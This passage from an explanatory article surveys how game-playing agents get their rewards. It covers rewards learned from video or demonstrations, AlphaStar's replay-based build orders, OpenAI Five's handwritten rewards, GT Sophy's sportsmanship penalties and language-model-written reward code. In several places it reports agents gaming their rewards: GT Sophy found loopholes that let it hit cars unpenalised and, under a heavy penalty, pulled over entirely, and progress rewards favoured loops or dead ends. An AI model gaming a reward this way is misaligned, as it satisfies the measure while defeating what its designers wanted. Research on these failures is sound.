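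The games were Catrap, a Game Boy puzzle game, and the opening of a Kirby platform game, up to the first boss. The researchers first checked whether a scorer trained on one Catrap level could order expert frames from another. In the table, each row is a test level and each column is what the scorer trained on. The last column is for a scorer trained on 70 Game Boy playthroughs from YouTube:

| Test level | No training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 7 | Level 8 | All levels | YouTube |
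|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.05 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 5 | −0.09 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
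| 6 | −0.07 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| 7 | −0.04 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 8 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

For the seven single-level scorers in the table, the correlation averages 0.82 on the training level and 0.40 on the others. Transfer can also work in one direction but not the other. Every scorer does fairly well on level 1, perhaps because it is simple, but training on level 1 doesn't help at all with level 3. The scorer trained on YouTube videos also averages 0.40, so training on a large mix of Game Boy games was about as useful here as training on a single other level of Catrap.

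The researchers then trained agents. As a comparison, they used a sparse reward that the agent received only when it completed the level. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Source of the reward | Catrap 2 | Catrap 4 | Catrap 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the level | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Scorer without training | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Scorer after training (main result) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
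| Scorer trained on a full Catrap playthrough | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Scorer trained on YouTube playthroughs of other games | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Scorer trained on videos of simulated robot arms | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Scorer trained on videos of sofa assembly | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

On Catrap, the trained scorer was a better source of reward than the game's own success signal. The success signal directly measures the task, which is to complete the level, but it gives an agent that rarely does so almost nothing to learn from. The scorer gives a reward every 15 steps. On Kirby, the success signal was clearly better.

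The differences between the trained scorers are less reliable. The first three rows average five runs and the other rows average three, and results on levels 4 and 6 often varied widely between runs. Success on level 2 fell from 1.00 to 0.33 when the agent received its reward only at the end of an episode.

### Goal or general progress?

The scorer trained on videos of robot arms did at least as well as the one trained on Catrap itself, even though those videos contain no information about how to win at Catrap. Training on videos of purposeful activity probably made the model better at working out which of two frames came first, and it could apply this to a puzzle game. Not every kind of video works, since the sofa videos clearly helped only on level 2, where an untrained scorer already led to success about half the time.

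The agent was a vision-language model whose prompt described the task, so the reward wasn't its only source of information about the goal. But the description can't have been essential, because the researchers also trained a small network without language, using the same reward every 15 steps, and it succeeded on levels 2, 4 and 6 in 79%, 27% and 100% of attempts.

Rewarding general progress is often enough, because in many levels a player who keeps reaching new places will eventually finish. But a scorer trained on a different level gave a reward of 0.66 to a character on level 3 that walked steadily into a dead end. Another gave only 0.15 to clear progress in Kirby, where the background moves. In the best run for each task, the correlation between the agent's average reward and its success over the course of training was 0.76 on Catrap's level 2 and 0.87 on level 4, but 0.42 on level 6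 and 0.13 on Kirby.

They also tested loops by splicing forward and reversed pieces of expert videos of a robot opening a door and of an agent in a maze. With one-second windows, the total reward kept rising during the loop, although there was no overall progress. Windows of three to five seconds mostly fixed this, while longer ones gave almost no reward during the loop. The window has to be short enough to give useful feedback but long enough to include the reversed part, and the right length presumably depends on the game.

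CoinRun separates steady progress from the player's actual goal more cleanly than any of these tests. An agent that runs past the coin produces frames that are as easy to put in order as those of an agent that stops to take it, and it produces more of them. A reward for orderly progress would therefore probably favour running past the coin to the wall.

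## How is human play used in the larger games where agents beat champions?

The agents that beat professionals at StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Gran Turismo did not train on rewards learned from demonstrations. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent, first learned to imitate human replays and later earned extra reward for following human build orders. OpenAI Five (Dota 2) and GT Sophy (Gran Turismo) trained on hand-written rewards, with almost no recorded play. All three games have a clear winner, so nobody had to infer the players' goal from recordings. Human play was useful when agents rarely found good strategies on their own, or when people cared about how an agent won.

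### Human build orders in StarCraft II

StarCraft II players gather resources, construct buildings and command an army, all in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that there are about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. A game lasts around ten minutes, and the result comes only at the end.

An agent that practises only to win can get stuck on one strategy. Suppose it has learned to fight with ground units. Flying units might be better, but an agent that builds a few and uses them badly will lose more often, so it learns to stop building them. It is very unlikely to hit on the thousands of correct steps that would make them pay off. AlphaStar's training used human replays to get around this:

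1. A network learned to predict players' actions in 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players, and then in 16,000 games won by much stronger players.
2. The resulting agents practised against one another, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. During this practice, they incurred a penalty when their action probabilities differed from those of the copied policy.
4. The main agents also earned rewards for following a strategy from a randomly chosen replay.

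The strategy in step 4 consisted of a build order (the first 20 buildings and units the player made) and a list of the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The agent received both as input. One reward depended on the edit distance between the player's build order and the agent's, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. If the replay begins "pylon, gateway, assimilator" and the agent builds "pylon, pylon, gateway, assimilator", the distance is 1. The other reward depended on the Hamming distance between the player's list and the agent's, which is the number of entries that differ. Each reward was active only 25% of the time during training.

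These rewards use demonstrations, but they aren't learned from them, as rewards are in T-REX and AIRL. The replay supplies a target, and people chose how to measure the distance from it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to record about a strategy took knowledge of StarCraft.

They tested how much each use of human data mattered in a smaller experiment, with one map, one of the game's three races and less training. The ratings below are on a scale where a bot that never acts has 0, the game's "very easy" bot has 418 and its "elite" bot has 603:

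| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Copying only, no practice | 936 |
| Copying, then practice | 1,020 |
| Same, with the penalty for departing from the copied policy | 1,400 |
| Same, with strategies from replays | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was worse than the very easy bot. Practice after copying human play added only 84 points, and including the penalty added another 380. The strategies from replays added 140 more, enough to win roughly six games in ten against the version without them. That last step added both extra inputs and extra rewards, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of the rewards alone.

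Copying alone put the full-scale agent above 84% of ranked players, and after 44 days of practice it was above 99.8%. In those ranked games it no longer had to follow a replay and could choose its own strategy. An earlier version, which had fewer limits on its speed and its view of the map, had won all ten games in two series against professionals, though one professional was not playing his usual race. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an open-source study of the same kind of training, also gave its agents strategies from strong players' replays.

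### A reward written by hand for Dota 2

OpenAI Five controlled a team of five heroes in Dota 2, where the aim is to destroy the other team's base. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), its only use of human game data was to vary the items that the heroes bought during training. What people knew about the game went into the reward instead. The designers rewarded things that players generally agree are good, including these:

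| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 |

Killing an enemy has a reward of −0.6 because the kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which have their own rewards, and the total would otherwise get too large. These interactions make such a table hard to write and hard for anyone else to check.

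The designers also adjusted the rewards in three ways. They subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that one team's gain was the other's loss. They multiplied everything except the reward for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise earn most of their reward late in the game. After 30 minutes, a barracks is therefore worth 6 × 0.6³ ≈ 1.3, well below the 5 for winning. Finally, they shared rewards within the team:

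hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing. With τ = 0.5, the first hero receives 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and each of the others receives 0.1. Training began with a low τ, which made it easier for each hero to learn from its own actions, and the aim was to raise τ to 1.

The shaping resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantees, so the table could in principle have changed which strategy was best. OpenAI Five still beat the world champions, OG, in both games of their April 2019 match. The match used a restricted version of Dota 2, and simple scripts handled some decisions, such as which items to buy.

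In a small experiment, an agent received a reward only for the result of the game. It still learned to beat a scripted bot consistently, reaching a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for the bot and 254 for the version that beat the champions. It needed much more practice than an agent with the full reward, and it played the early game less well. The handwritten reward therefore mainly saved time, at least up to that level. AlphaStar used replays to address a similar problem, which is that a win comes too late for an agent to learn from it which early decisions were good. Developers can write hints into the reward when they have no replays, and may need fewer hints if they have plenty.

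### Fast and fair driving in Gran Turismo

GT Sophy, Sony's agent for the realistic racing game Gran Turismo, learned without demonstrations. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe its reward as a "hand-tuned" sum of several terms. The main one is progress, measured in metres along the track's centre line since the last observation. While off the course, the agent gets no progress reward and receives a penalty that on most tracks grows with the square of its speed, so cutting a corner twice as fast quadruples the penalty. Other terms penalise hitting walls and letting the tyres slip.

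Rewarding progress alone didn't teach the agent to race. Behind a fast opponent, it could earn plenty of reward by following without risking a collision. The researchers added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it. An agent that repeatedly drops back and overtakes should therefore gain little, unlike the boat in CoastRunners.

Fair driving was much harder to specify. Some contact between cars is normal in racing, and human judges called stewards decide who deserves a penalty. Their decisions depend on context, including what happens to the cars afterwards. The agent received data from the game on whether a collision had happened, but not on who was at fault.

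Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the attempts to teach GT Sophy sportsmanship. A penalty for every collision made early agents too timid, and with a very large penalty the agent pulled over, let everyone pass and then drove on alone. The team considered training a network on labelled collisions to decide who was to blame. This would have made part of the reward learned, but they didn't have enough labelled data. They wrote rules for assigning blame instead, but every version had loopholes that let the agent hit other cars without a penalty. A week before GT Sophy's first public race, test drivers said its aggressive driving would get it thrown out.

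The final reward combined a small penalty for any collision with larger ones for clearer offences. The penalty for running into the car in front grew with the square of the difference in speed, so it was nine times as large at a difference of 30 km/h as at 10 km/h. On one track, the agent was also penalized for collisions that were probably its fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. The small general penalty closed the loopholes, and by then the agent drove well enough near other cars that this penalty no longer made it timid.

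GT Sophy's team lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021 and beat them by 104 to 52 in October. In the last October race, GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

The agent's racing etiquette also depended on its training opponents, so changing them could spoil it even if the reward was right. With the same reward, agents that practised against only the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, while those that practised against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) describes a successor that drives from images and consistently beats the built-in drivers in Gran Turismo 7.

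### Learning from human laps

Weaver, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *BeTAIL*, did use a learned reward in Gran Turismo. They had recordings of 49 laps of the Lago Maggiore track by different expert players. First, they trained a network to predict a player's next action from the last few moments of driving. They then froze this clone and trained a second policy to make small corrections:

action = clone's action + correction, limited to between −α and α

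Steering ranges from −1 to 1, and α was 0.05, so the agent could never act very differently from the clone. The corrections were trained on GAIL's reward, with the human laps as the demonstrations.

This set-up allows an unusually direct comparison between a learned and a designed reward. Weaver and colleagues trained the same kind of corrections on a handwritten reward for progress, with a penalty for leaving the track. They also trained an agent on the handwritten reward from scratch:

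| Agent | Practice steps | Laps finished | Lap time (s) | Steering change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone + learned reward | 8 million | 100% | 129.2 | 0.014 |
| Clone + handwritten reward | 8 million | 94.2% | 135.3 | 0.013 |
| Handwritten reward only | 8 million | 41.5% | 131.2 | 0.093 |
| Clone + learned reward | 17 million | 100% | 125.9 | 0.014 |
| Handwritten reward only | 17 million | 95% | 126.1 | 0.067 |
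| Human players | – | – | 121.5 | 0.007 |

When agents started from the clone and had the same amount of practice, the learned reward led to laps about six seconds faster than the handwritten one. The researchers suspect that it guided the agent better. With more practice, the agent trained from scratch on the handwritten reward nearly caught up, though each of the 17-million-step results comes from a single run.

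The smooth steering came from the clone, since the corrected agents were about equally smooth under either reward. An agent trained on the discriminator's reward without a clone jerked the wheel back and forth and sometimes lost control. GAIL's discriminator scores one moment at a time, so it may fail to detect patterns that only appear over several moments. Allowing larger corrections made the laps faster but the steering less smooth.

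Weaver and colleagues also started from a clone trained on one track and let it practise on another, for which they had 12 human laps. The clone couldn't finish a lap by itself, but the corrected agent quickly learned to. On a third track, one recorded lap was enough for the corrections when the clone had trained on four other tracks. This is good evidence that driving habits carry over to new tracks, but weaker evidence that a reward does, because the discriminator trained again on laps from each new track.

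BeTAIL drove 3.6% slower than its demonstrators. GT Sophy's average lap on Lago Maggiore, in a different car, was about as fast as the best human lap on record. But GT Sophy had practised for more than 45,000 driving hours and BeTAIL for at most 472, so the gap doesn't show that GT Sophy's designed reward was better. BeTAIL also raced without opponents, so its experiments don't test whether a discriminator could learn racing etiquette.

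### Writing the reward from a sentence

The approach described earlier, in which a language model writes and revises the reward, needs neither demonstrations nor an expert designer. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, gave a language model a list of the game's variables and the goal "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The system then repeated the following steps four times:

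1. The language model writes ten reward functions as code.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with earlier judgements of the agents' driving.
3. An agent trains on each of the five.
4. A vision-language model compares every pair of agents, using video and data from the game, and a Bradley–Terry model turns its choices into a ranking.
5. A person watches the best agent and comments on it, and the language model revises that agent's reward.

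The researchers ran the whole procedure ten times. An agent counted as valid if its collision time and its time off the course were no worse than those of the worst of five GT Sophy agents:

| Version | Valid final agents | Finished higher than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system, no human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

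A few written comments per run were therefore enough to match, and sometimes beat, a reward that experts had refined over years. Without the comments, most agents broke the limits on collisions or leaving the course. All the tests used one car on one track, against the game's built-in drivers.

The vision-language model's choice of the better agent matched people's judgements 74% of the time, close to the 79% rate at which people agreed with one another. Without the game's data, using video alone, the rate fell to 63%, so a judge like this would be less useful in a game that provides only the screen. The filter in step 2, which uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient described earlier, probably contributed little. The coefficient predicted which rewards would train better agents only after about 100 judgements, and each run collected ten per round.

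The method uses as much practice as four full GT Sophy runs before the final agent starts training, because it trains five agents in each of four rounds and gives each agent a fifth of GT Sophy's normal training.

### Style, manners and human-likeness

A reward for winning doesn't depend on how the player wins. A driver who pushes a rival off the road and one who waits for a clean chance to pass get the same reward if both finish first. Recordings of human play show this difference, which could be their most useful contribution in games that already have a clear winner.

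*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI research has focused on how well agents make decisions and neglected their style. It proposes measuring style by grouping game situations into a limited number of states and comparing what players do in each. It traces human-like play to the body, the mind, and social and cultural agreement. Designers and researchers have handled these sources differently in the games above.

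Physical limits are easy to impose by rule. AlphaStar could make at most 22 actions in five seconds, and OpenAI Five took between 167 and 267 milliseconds to react. Such limits don't always weaken an agent. Removing AlphaStar's limit lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,392, possibly because the agent then practised fast manoeuvres instead of new strategies.

Habits are harder to write into a reward function, and recordings of human play help more with them. AlphaStar could select units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than people can, but it didn't seem to use this advantage. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to what it had learned from human play. BeTAIL is a clearer case, because its agents steered much more smoothly than the one trained only on the handwritten reward. In both examples, the agents got these habits by copying human actions and staying close to the copied behavior, without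 a reward function that described the habits.

Racing etiquette depends on what people consider acceptable, and recordings of good drivers may not teach it well. Careful drivers rarely cause collisions, so a learner would have few examples of what not to do, and it would still need to know who was at fault in each collision. Stewards' decisions contain that information, but Sony AI didn't have enough of them.

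Written instructions can specify some styles more easily than recordings can. Ma and colleagues asked their system for an agent that races in reverse and for one that drifts as much as possible. The people who watched judged that one run was enough for each, and nobody had to demonstrate either skill. Recordings seem most useful for qualities that people recognise but struggle to put into words, such as the way a particular player brakes into a corner.

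### Copying play at scale

The main alternative to learning a reward is to copy far more play. OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining), the Minecraft network that the BASALT organisers gave to contestants in 2022, learned from ordinary online videos, which don't include the players' key presses and mouse movements. To fill these in, the researchers first paid people to record about 2,000 hours of play along with their inputs. They used this data to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers a player's action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the result. If a tree trunk breaks and a block of wood appears, the player was almost certainly holding down the attack button.

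The model then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and VPT was trained by behavioural cloning to predict these guessed labels from past frames alone. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the agent to make a diamond pickaxe, a long task even for skilled players. The handwritten reward gave points for each item needed along the way, and a penalty kept the agent close to the cloned policy, as in AlphaStar. The agent made the pickaxe in about 2.5% of ten-minute attempts, while an agent that started without the cloned policy earned almost no reward. MineCLIP, by contrast, used online Minecraft videos to learn a reward.

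Several newer agents also rely on copying human play. *Pixels to Play* trains an agent on several games, using labelled recordings and public videos whose actions an inverse dynamics model has inferred. *GameWAM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the VPT recordings to train a model that predicts the next frames and the player's next actions. This training uses no reward and only reduces the difference between the model's predictions and the recordings. Predicting the frames is meant to teach the model how the game responds to actions, which plain cloning leaves out.

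GameWAM plans a long sequence of actions, carries out the first part, then looks at the screen again and makes a new plan. In Minecraft, it was competitive with other agents and needed fewer actions. The model builds each plan from random noise. When the researchers reused the same noise for successive plans, the agent sometimes kept turning on the spot, so an agent that copies good play can still behave in ways that no player did.

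Guo and colleagues also describe other recent game agents. Game-TARS trains on a large mixture of games and computer tasks using ordinary keyboard and mouse actions, Lumine combines reasoning with real-time control in large 3D worlds, and OpenHA reasons in terms of broader actions before choosing key presses. Guo and colleagues credit these agents with advances in the form of the actions and the scale of training, none of which is a new way to infer a player's reward.

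DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, relies more on a learned model to judge play. It is built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and first learns to follow instructions in 3D games from human demonstrations. In a new game, Gemini proposes tasks and estimates a reward for each attempt based on whether the agent did what was asked. The scored attempts are used to train the next version, so the agent can improve in games for which it has no human recordings. Mistakes in Gemini's reward estimates can also carry over into that training.
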